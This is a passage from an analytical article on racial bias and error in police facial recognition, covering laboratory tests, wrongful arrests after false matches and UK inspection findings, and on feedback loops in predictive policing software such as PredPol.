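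Still, multiplying the laboratory's rates by 25,000 searches a month would not give a reliable count of false matches, because the real gallery is about 100 times larger than the test gallery. If comparisons were independent, the larger gallery would raise the overall false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 from 2.7% to about 94%. But police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw show that only 56% of searches at the lower setting returned any potential match, true or false.

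There are several likely reasons. Blurred security camera images can get lower match scores against everybody. If suspects resemble the people police arrest, most are white men, the group with the lowest false positive rate in the test. False matches also cluster, as described above. The test is good evidence that the software performs differently across groups under the same conditions, but it is a poor guide to how many people the software wrongly picks out each month.

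### A replacement with no errors in the test

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same 401 people and a gallery of almost the same size. The correct match scored at least 3,981 whenever the person was in the gallery, and no stranger scored above 3,051 when the person was absent. Any threshold between those scores, such as 3,500, found every true match and produced no false ones, so error rates did not differ between groups.

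Gaps did appear outside that range. The fairest comparison with Cognitec is at thresholds where the two algorithms make about the same number of false matches overall:

| False positive identification rate | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
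| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Idemia's errors are spread far more evenly, partly because its software makes more false matches for white people. The remaining differences at this setting were not statistically significant. If the wide gap between true and false scores holds up in practice, nobody would need to run the software at such a low threshold. At very high thresholds, it missed true matches more often for some groups than for others. When it found 95% of true matches overall, it missed 9.8% of those for Black women and 4.7% of those for Black men.

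A perfect score on 401 people is limited evidence, partly because only 60 of them were Black women. If one Black woman in 20 had a face that triggered a false match, a sample of 60 would still include none of them about once in 20 tries. A gallery 100 times larger would also contain closer lookalikes, which would raise the highest score for a stranger. The margin between 3,051 and 3,981 allows for some increase, but only a test with a larger gallery and realistic probe images could show whether it is wide enough.

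The laboratory's definition of fairness also has a flaw. It counts a system as equitable if performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation isn't statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people affected. The second criterion makes a smaller test easier to pass, because small samples rarely give significant results. At a threshold where Idemia's overall false positive rate was 5%, the rate was 6.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people. That difference was not significant (p = 0.088; chance alone would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time), so the system would pass. If the test had included twice as many people, the system might well have failed. This problem doesn't arise at the recommended settings, where there were no errors to compare.

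Police didn't switch to the replacement as soon as it was bought. In March 2026, Jones told Parliament that police would try out the new service "in the coming months" before any decision on a rollout. She said one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office says it will recommend settings based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor fairness once the system is in use. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes Guardian reporting that, in November 2026, police inspectors found the algorithm for retrospective searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

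### Old software, poor photographs and racial categories

Defenders of face recognition often say that the best algorithms now show small gaps or none, and the Idemia results and NIST's results from as early as 2019 support them. But the risk to a person in a police gallery depends on which algorithm the police have installed. The Cognitec version in the Police National Database dates from 2020. By late 2025 the company had released several newer versions, which one of its managers told Biometric Update were more accurate and much less biased. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and dropped it in 2025 without ever updating it. A claim for or against face recognition has to specify the product, its version and the threshold.

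Image quality is a more serious problem. The 401 people in the laboratory's photographs were in focus, with their eyes open and about 200 pixels between their eyes. Police probe images are often much worse. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors found that some users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made the search less reliable. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that low-quality custody photographs also cause problems. NIST found unequal false positives even with good application photographs, and the laboratory photographed every group in the same way, so poor images don't account for the gaps. But the laboratory's success rates are probably higher than police would get in everyday searches. How poor images change the gap between groups is unknown, and the laboratory warns that police may need different thresholds for images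 of different quality.

Evidence from real use is harder to get. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Federal regulators banned the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years, and noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. The case shows unequal error outside a laboratory, but we can't tell from it how much was due to the algorithm, because the cameras, watchlist photographs or staff might also have differed from store to store.

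More and more of the British evidence also depends on the same 401 people. After the tests of NEC, Cognitec and Idemia products, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) used the collection again to test Corsight's live recognition software. Reusing it makes the products easy to compare, but if these people are unusual in some way (professional extras may be better than most at posing for a camera), every test has the same flaw.

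The tests also group people differently. *Gender Shades* used skin type, NIST used country of birth for some photographs and recorded race for others, and the National Physical Laboratory used the ethnicity that people chose for themselves. The groups "darker-skinned", "born in West Africa" and "Black" may overlap, but they are defined differently. "Asian" in the laboratory's analysis mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background, while NIST's highest error rates for Asian people were for East Asians. The laboratory did not publish a separate error rate for the 24 people in its test who described themselves as mixed or other.

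## Following a false match to a wrongful arrest

A false match does harm only when someone acts on it. In a retrospective search, the software returns a candidate list of faces, most similar first, and an operator picks one. An investigator then looks for other evidence, and a judge may have to approve a warrant before anyone makes an arrest. Lawyers and journalists trace how a false match led to an arrest by collecting the paperwork from each step and comparing it with what the police could have found out at the time.

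### The Fargo bank fraud case

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card took thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and surveillance cameras filmed her. According to charging documents described in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, police used facial recognition to identify the woman as Angela Lipps. Lipps is a 50-year-old grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, who says she has never been on an aeroplane.

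Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the search. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said they used Clearview AI and that it "identified a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Clearview's database holds more than 60 billion images copied from websites and social media. Even at a false match rate of one in a billion, a search of 60 billion faces would return, on average, about 60 pictures of strangers. A database that size probably contains a close lookalike for almost anyone, whether or not it contains the culprit.

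A Fargo detective compared the match with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence photo, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. Police then obtained a warrant, and US marshals arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July. Fargo police had not contacted her first. Because the charges came from another state, she counted as a fugitive, and a Tennessee jail held her for 108 days. O'Neal, in *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*, notes that she could not get bail. A court in the arresting state mostly checks that the papers are in order and that the prisoner is the person they name, and it doesn't reweigh the evidence behind the charge.

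Officers took Lipps to North Dakota at the end of October, but nobody interviewed her properly until 19 December. Her bank records, which had existed since the spring, showed that she was more than 1,200 miles from Fargo at the time of the fraud. All charges were dismissed on 24 December, five days after the interview and 163 days after her arrest.

Zibolski said his department had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI to assist in identification". A person carried out those steps, but comparing more photographs of Lipps with the video was unlikely to reveal the mistake. The software had picked her because she looked like the woman in the video, so other photographs of her were bound to look like the woman too.

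To use invented numbers, suppose a detective comparing two photographs says they show the same woman 95% of the time when they do, 1% of the time when one shows a random stranger, and 60% of the time when one shows a stranger whom software has picked as a close lookalike. The detective's agreement would multiply the odds that a suspect was the culprit by 95 if police had found her some other way, but by only about 1.6 if they had found her through a facial recognition search. Bank records, phone locations and travel bookings are much better checks, because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

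By March 2026 the police had admitted mistakes in the investigation but would not apologise (Reason, *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed*, 2026). Lipps sued the city and the detective in September. She wants a jury trial (Coen, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, 2026). The city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

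### Robert Williams and the photo line-up

Detroit police had made similar mistakes more than five years earlier. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters over the theft of watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A facial recognition search comparing a still from the shop's security video with state photographs had ranked his expired driving licence photograph ninth. Detectives received a report stating in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest (the reasonable grounds that American law requires). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented Williams in a lawsuit, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) says officers later admitted that the computer had got it wrong.

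Detroit's police put Williams's picture in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who chose him. But she had seen the theft only on video.

A genuine eyewitness might have made the same choice. In a fair line-up, an innocent suspect should resemble the culprit no more than the other people do. Facial recognition breaks that condition because it selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness who picks the most familiar face will tend to pick the software's candidate. In 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after the victim of a Detroit carjacking picked her out of a line-up that followed a facial recognition search.

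The table shows where the errors in the Lipps and Williams cases could have ended.

| Step | What could have stopped the error | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Rejecting a picture too poor to search | Detroit's still showed a man in a cap who never faced the camera |
| Candidate list | Treating every candidate as a possible stranger | Detroit pursued the ninth candidate, and Fargo a lookalike from a huge database |
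| Officer's review | Looking for evidence other than appearance | Fargo's detective compared more photographs |
| Photo line-up | Asking someone who saw the culprit | Detroit asked someone who had watched the video |
| Warrant | Requiring evidence beyond the resemblance | Judges depend on what detectives tell them |
| Alibi | Asking for one before the arrest | Neither department asked |

Williams also had an alibi, since he had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft. Checking alibis takes the least effort of the six checks and would probably have cleared both him and Lipps. Police sometimes have good reason not to question a suspect before an arrest, such as a risk that the suspect will flee or destroy evidence, but that doesn't explain why Lipps waited another 50 days for an interview after reaching North Dakota.

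### Do reviewers defer to the software?

Experiments suggest that people are influenced by a match they are supposed to be checking. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label saying that a computer or a person had already judged the faces to be the same person or different people. The labels moved ratings towards the earlier decision by about one step on the scale. The effect was the same whether the label credited a computer or a human, so people may defer to any earlier decision rather than to machines in particular. If so, a second human reviewer who knows the first one's decision would help less than it seems.

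Reviewers also make many mistakes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points.

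Neither experiment put a police officer under pressure to solve a crime, but real cases fit their results. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the software's match was the key evidence police used against that alibi. They later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined an ACLU lawsuit against the department. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticizes police there for treating possible matches as probable cause instead of as leads.

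Liberty Investigates describes a British case in which Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after an automated search flagged him. The force later told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But it denied racial profiling, saying that officers had made their own assessment of the images before the arrest. Howard and colleagues' result undermines that defence, because officers who know about a match are not assessing the images afresh.

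Staff don't always defer to the software, though. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 positive matches or leads (1.5%) from 3,813 Police Scotland searches of the national database in 2023–24. Unless the software returned almost no candidates, staff must have rejected most of them. Cases like Choudhury's come from the few candidates who pass that first check. These are likely to be the closest lookalikes, and they reach the investigator with a colleague's approval.

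### What British inspectors found

When the Home Office published the evidence of bias in the national police search, it argued that human checks protected the public. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* stated that police were confident in their training, processes and working practices. The Home Office also asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine them.

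The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the gallery includes people who should not be in it.

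CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, adds that police did not always log their searches. Citing the inspection, it reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Somebody therefore had to decide whether a face was the right one in about 216,000 searches. If leads were as rare as in Scotland, about 4,400 searches would have produced one. The match rate and the Scottish lead rate come from different years and possibly different settings, so the gap between them is only a rough indication of how many possible matches people have to rule out.

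The inspectors' findings weaken the Home Office's argument considerably. If some investigators don't know that a match needs checking, their checks can't reliably protect the groups whom the algorithm wrongly flags more often. But the inspectors described wrongful arrest only as a risk, and they reported "a small number of cases" without giving a rate. "Inappropriate investigative action" could mean anything from a wasted visit to an arrest. The findings therefore don't show how many people the bias has harmed.

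Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers were treating matches as evidence. Pete Fussey, a University of Southampton professor who formerly advised police on facial recognition, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' acknowledgement of its "exciting possibilities" and said police were committed to using it responsibly. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data protection regulator had also found better compliance with live cameras than with stored images.

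### Faces scanned per arrest

Live recognition gives officers a chance to correct a false match on the spot, because the person is standing in front of them. Officers in London handled Shaun Thompson's stop badly, but it ended after 30 minutes. Much of the argument over live cameras is about how many people they scan for each arrest.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
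| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Western Australia trial | 1,380,882 | 122 | 11,300 |
| Essex | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |
| London, from CaraComp | 1.7 million | 44 | 38,600 |

The last row comes from the headline of CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Security* (2026) and is hard to reconcile with the first row. Croydon is in London, and at Croydon's arrest rate, 1.7 million scans would have led to about 626 arrests, not 44. The headline may combine scans and arrests from different periods or kinds of deployment, so it is a poor guide to how often scans in London normally lead to arrests.

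Even a reliable ratio of faces scanned to arrests is a poor measure of accuracy. If one passer-by in 18,800 were wanted, a perfect system would scan 18,800 faces per arrest. Lowering the threshold for a match could improve the ratio while producing many more false alerts. The rate of false alerts is more informative. Western Australia Police reported nine false alerts, or 6.5 per million faces, compared with about two per million in Croydon. According to Bot Mutiny, Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the Australian police calculated their error rate.

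The ratio is more useful for judging whether the scanning is worthwhile. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) gives totals of 13.3 million faces scanned in 613 deployments in England and Wales between 2015 and September 2025, or about 21,700 faces per deployment. An average deployment would produce about eight arrests at Croydon's ratio and one at Essex's.

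Whether that justifies the officers' time depends partly on what the arrests were for. One arrest for rape may justify a day's work when ten arrests for missed court dates would not. Some correct alerts lead to other outcomes, such as a check that a sex offender is obeying a court order. Whether 18,800 scans are too many depends on how much a scan harms someone the system does not flag. People who think it does no harm will care mainly about false alerts and police time, while people who regard every scan as a search will object to the ratio even if every alert is correct.

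### The police case

Police have stronger examples from retrospective searches, which can identify a stranger on video. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. South Wales Police ran facial recognition on security camera images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. A court jailed him for life in 2021. The factsheet also cites a study by the same force in which identifications took around 14 days without the technology and typically minutes with it.

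Those are real benefits, particularly when a violent attacker might strike again. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which announces new legislation, credits the technology with helping police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Faster identification could also spare innocent people from being questioned. But the technology can produce a wrong name as quickly as a right one, and the 14-day comparison measures only speed. Checking Lipps's bank records would have taken up some of the time saved but kept most of the benefit.

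Police also made wrongful arrests before they had facial recognition, often because an eyewitness picked the wrong person. A fair study would compare wrongful arrests per thousand investigations with and without the software. It would also have to make that comparison within each kind of crime, since detectives are more likely to use facial recognition when they have a picture but no obvious suspect.

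### Known cases and hidden ones

Nobody keeps an official count of wrongful arrests after false matches in the United States. The ACLU, journalists and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, track the known cases. By August 2023 the ACLU knew of three in Detroit alone, according to Fortune (2023). Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* called Lipps at least the ninth American affected, while in June 2026 CBS News put the total at over a dozen. The totals may differ because some people successfully challenge an accusation before it leads to jail, and the outlets may not all count them.

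In early 2024, the Innocence Project listed seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people. This is consistent with the higher false positive rates that laboratories have measured for Black faces, but it could also reflect who the police search for. If three-quarters of searches were for Black suspects and the software had the same error rate for every group, there would still be about a 44% chance that six or more of seven errors involved Black people. Three of the six happened in Detroit, where more than three-quarters of residents are Black. The seven cases are only about half of those now known.

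How often searches end in a wrongful arrest is even harder to estimate. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that the company had run nearly a million searches for American police. Comparing a dozen known errors with that figure gives only weak evidence that errors are extremely rare, because the figure came from the company and covers only one product, and the known errors are only those that somebody traced.

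Tracing an error takes luck. Lipps had bank records that showed where she was. Someone who spent the day at home alone might have no such evidence, and someone facing months in jail might plead guilty to get out. Others never learn that software was involved. Choudhury found out only after he filed a complaint, a week after his arrest. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, Britain would have about 29 such arrests a year. Where officers had not logged the search, even an inspector going through the files could miss its link to the arrest.

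## Measuring who is watched most

Surveillance can burden people even when it identifies them correctly. An officer who photographs a woman's face and confirms her name has still taken up her time and treated her as a suspect. Exposure, meaning how often a system scans people or sends officers to them, is therefore a harm separate from error. More exposure also leads to more errors. If software wrongly matches one scan in 1,000 for every group, a group that police scan four times as often per person will get four times as many false matches per person.

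Researchers measure a group's exposure to surveillance by comparing its share of scans or patrols with its share of a wider population. The result depends heavily on which population they choose.

### Face scans by phone in South Wales

In South Wales, police officers can use a phone to photograph someone and search for the face among custody photographs and other stored images. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Operator Initiated Facial Recognition (OIFR) Legal Mandate* (2024) gives 14 December 2024 as the proposed start date for OIFR. Wilding and Dathan (2026) report in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* that officers typically use such scans when someone refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one.

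Big Brother Watch obtained the South Wales figures for 2025 through a freedom-of-information request. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's report on the figures, says officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under 10. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, or about 65 of the 271. They are about 7% of the area's residents and 11% of the people police arrest there.

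Ethnic minority people made up 7% of the population but 24% of the scans, or 3.4 times their population share. Counting everyone else as white, white people made up 93% of the population and 76% of the scans, a ratio of 0.82. Dividing 3.4 by 0.82 shows that ethnic minority people were scanned at about 4.2 times the white rate. The same calculation for arrests gives 2.6 times the white rate.

| Comparison group | Ethnic minority share | Scans expected out of 271 | Scan rate relative to white people | 95% range |
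|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 7% | 19 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 5.4 |
| People arrested | 11% | 30 | 2.6 | 1.9 to 3.3 |

The ranges allow for the small sample, but they treat each scan as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow if officers scanned several people at one incident. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain why there were 65 scans when arrests would predict 30. The sample is too small for us to conclude much about any single ethnic group, or about the 14 children.

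Neither comparison group is ideal. Residents differ from the people officers meet, because officers spend a lot of time in city centres and Cardiff is more diverse than the rest of the force's area. People arrested are closer to the people officers deal with, but officers also decide whom to arrest. Suppose that ethnic minority people were 6% of those who had done something arrestable, and that officers arrested them twice as readily as white people. They would then make up 11% of arrests, and a baseline drawn from arrests would include that bias.

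Arrests are also irrelevant to many of the scans. Just over half concerned someone suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. Officers ran others because they thought a person might come to harm, and about one in 10 was for a suspected missing person.

A better comparison group would be everyone whose identity an officer had reason to doubt. Police could record those encounters, note which ended in a scan, and compare the rates across ethnic groups. They could also compare what happened after a match. Officers took no further action in a third of the cases where the software found one. If that happened more often with ethnic minority people, it would suggest that officers were scanning them on weaker grounds.

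The force told the Guardian that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and that it would keep its approach under review, but said the number of scans was small and the technology was in its infancy. The regulator's report, ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025), says that auditors had watched the phone-scan pilot and given feedback, but had made no formal recommendations, also because the pilot was so new. When the two forces launched the app, Big Brother Watch had already said that trial data showed disproportionate scanning of ethnic minorities.

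### Forecasting where to patrol

Software used to direct police patrols can also expose people to surveillance. Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and police then patrol those places or watch those people. Academics at the University of California, Los Angeles developed PredPol, one of the best-known systems. It divided a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and gave officers a list of boxes to patrol each shift.

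PredPol's method came from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of crime in an area at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum adds a contribution from each past crime, which occurred at time tᵢ. Each crime leads to θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how fast its influence fades. With made-up values of θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the expected rate by 0.03 crimes a day at first, and the effect halves about every week.

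The formula does not include race, and the company presented this as a safeguard. But the formula uses recorded crimes, and some crimes are recorded only because an officer was there to see them.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published predictive policing algorithm on 2010 police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, to forecast drug crime in 2011. They compared the forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and the census. The estimate suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The algorithm repeatedly flagged the areas with many arrests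 and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

Oakland's police had turned the software down, so no officer ever followed these forecasts. PredPol's defenders also objected that the software didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked. She said that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. She had chosen drug crime because police records of it can be checked against health surveys, and burglary has no comparable check.

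PredPol did forecast drug crime for some of its customers, contrary to the objection that it didn't. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, found that PredPol had produced nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. The company said it advised police against such uses but left the choice to them.

### How equal crime becomes unequal records

A feedback loop arises when a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but officers happen to have recorded 11 crimes in North and nine in South. Each week a patrol finds 10 crimes, divided between the districts according to the time it spends in each, and nobody else reports any.

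| How the patrol divides its time | North's records after 10 weeks | South's records | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always where there are more records | 111 | 9 | 92.5% |
| In proportion to the records | 66 | 54 | 55% |
| Equally | 61 | 59 | 51% |

Always patrolling North, the district with more recorded crimes, increases its lead from two recorded crimes to 102. The seemingly fairer method of dividing patrol time in proportion to the records keeps North's share at 55% forever, because the patrol finds crime where it looks, so the new records repeat the original split.

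Ensign and colleagues studied a version that includes chance. Each day an officer picks a district at random, with odds set by past records, and any crime the officer finds is added to the records. They represented this as an urn of coloured balls, where drawing a colour adds another ball of that colour. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and luck. If each district starts with one recorded crime, every final split is equally likely, from almost no patrols in North to almost all of them.

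The outcome is worse if crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. When the two districts have equal records, A will supply 47.6% of the next batch of crime records, which matches its share of the crime. But the officer then visits A less often, so A supplies a smaller share of the following batch. This repeats until A's share approaches zero and the officer visits only B.

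Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where officers are sent. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that these reports don't remove the loop, but by their formula the remaining error can be small. In the estimates they used for two busy areas of Oakland, the busier one had 57% of the pair's daily drug use. The model sends every patrol there when it uses only crimes that officers discover, but about 60% when it gives discovered and reported crimes equal weight. When they simulated PredPol instead of the urn model, the forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

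The paper proposes a simple correction: discard more of the records of discovered crimes from places that police visit often. If North gets 90% of the patrols and South 10%, and crime is equal, officers will find 90 crimes in North for every 10 in South. Keeping 10% of North's records and 90% of South's leaves nine from each. This works when officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, but it would not correct for officers who search people more readily in one district than in the other.

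A forecast based on the Oakland records would be badly skewed even before any feedback loop began. The busiest area had 609 recorded drug incidents and a randomly chosen area had seven, though estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busiest area.

The model also assumes that patrols don't prevent crime. If they do, extra patrols could reduce recorded crime in an area and shift the forecasts elsewhere.

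### Six million real forecasts

The Markup's investigation used PredPol's actual forecasts, which the news site Gizmodo had found on an unsecured web page. The Markup's reporters compared 5.9 million forecasts, made for 38 American police departments between 2018 and 2021, with census data on each area's residents.

They defined the most-targeted areas as the 5% of census neighbourhoods with the most forecasts. Compared with the whole jurisdiction, these areas had a larger share of Black residents in 25 of the 38 places, of Latino residents in 21, and of white residents in only eight. In 27 places they had a larger share of households earning under $45,000. The Latino share was larger in barely more than half the places, so the evidence for that pattern is much weaker than the evidence for a low share of white residents.

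Some areas received forecasts almost constantly. PredPol generated 12,187 forecasts for one neighbourhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, about 19 a day. The company said the police department had mistakenly set up too many shifts, which produced repeats.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, argued that areas got more forecasts because their residents reported more crime. In effect, he compared forecasts with where victims call the police, while The Markup compared them with where people live. Residents of a high-crime area may want more patrols, and cutting forecasts to match the area's population could leave victims with less protection. But reported crime is a fair basis for comparison only if people in different areas are equally willing to call the police. The Markup could not test how often the forecast crimes happened.

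One of PredPol's founders led a 2018 study of how the software would have distributed patrols in Indianapolis. It estimated that Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company didn't adopt the change because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

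Forecasts are also an imperfect measure of who is watched, because officers can ignore them. In Plainfield, New Jersey, records showed officers responding to less than 2% of the forecasts, though the department may not have logged every visit. In the departments that supplied arrest data, The Markup found no strong link between forecasts and arrests. It therefore has good evidence of where the software recommended patrols, but only weak evidence about whether anyone was watched more as a result.

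### The Los Angeles experiment

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrest records from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time to spare. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. The officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked them.

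Across the divisions as a whole, the racial makeup of arrests was nearly the same on the algorithm's days as on the other days (p = 0.70), and total arrests did not rise significantly. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. The table's figures for North Hollywood are adjusted for an unequal number of days.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst | Arrests in boxes, algorithm | Black share, analyst | Black share, algorithm |
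|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26% | 26% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% |

The algorithm had picked boxes with more crime, and arrests per reported crime did not rise significantly in any division. In Foothill, they fell from 14.9% to 8.5%. The differences in racial makeup inside the boxes were not significant either (p = 0.40).

That is useful evidence against the claim that forecasts increase the minority share of arrests, though it is stronger for the divisions than for the boxes. In Southwest, the division-wide figures rule out a rise of more than about three percentage points in the Black share of arrests. Inside Southwest's boxes, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of four points to a rise of 17. Yet only about 6% of all arrests on the algorithm's days happened inside the boxes, so the division-wide figures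 mostly describe policing that the forecasts didn't direct.

People's exposure to arrest can also change while the racial share of arrests stays the same. Arrests of Black people in Southwest's boxes rose from 71 to 158. Since arrests in the whole division didn't rise, the algorithm may only have moved arrests between streets, but that still affects people who live where arrests increased.

Both maps sent officers to supposed hot spots, so if the analysts' choices were biased, the trial was not designed to distinguish them from those of an equally biased algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased. They also acknowledge that stops and searches might have increased without more arrests, though they thought this unlikely. The trial could not isolate a feedback loop either, because the two kinds of map alternated within the same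 division, and any crimes that officers recorded because of one map could influence later maps of both kinds. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, as Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version.

### Victims' reports and arrests

The Oakland and Los Angeles results differ partly because the studies covered different crimes. The Los Angeles algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims. Victims report a stolen car whether or not a patrol was nearby, so an extra patrol adds few records and the feedback loop is weak. The Oakland study used drug crimes. Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so the records largely reflect where officers search.

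Lum argued that the choice makes no difference to her main point, since willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods. She is right that victims' reports can be biased. If people in one district distrust the police and don't call them, forecasts will send too few patrols there. But a bias that stays the same is less dangerous than one that grows, and the bias grows only if patrols create new records. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for forecasts that use arrests, crimes where officers have discretion, or personal information.

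Police in Pittsburgh tried a design that took these risks into account. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) forecast only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are around. The researchers split every police zone in two, randomly chose which half would get extra patrols first, and switched halves every week. They used a 12-month average to find places with persistent violence and a small neural network to find temporary flare-ups. The temporary hot spots covered 9.0% of the city over the year, compared with 1.8% for the persistent ones, so the burden of the patrols was more spread out.

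Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the hot spots that got extra patrols than in those policed as usual, a difference of 24 crimes. There were also 25 fewer non-white victims. Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each. Fitzpatrick and colleagues credit the police policy of talking to residents and avoiding aggressive enforcement. They did not measure how residents felt about the patrols, and they say other cities should study that before copying the programme. The trial shows that heavier patrolling need not lead to more arrests, and that it may also protect the people who are watched more.

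### Systems in use in 2026

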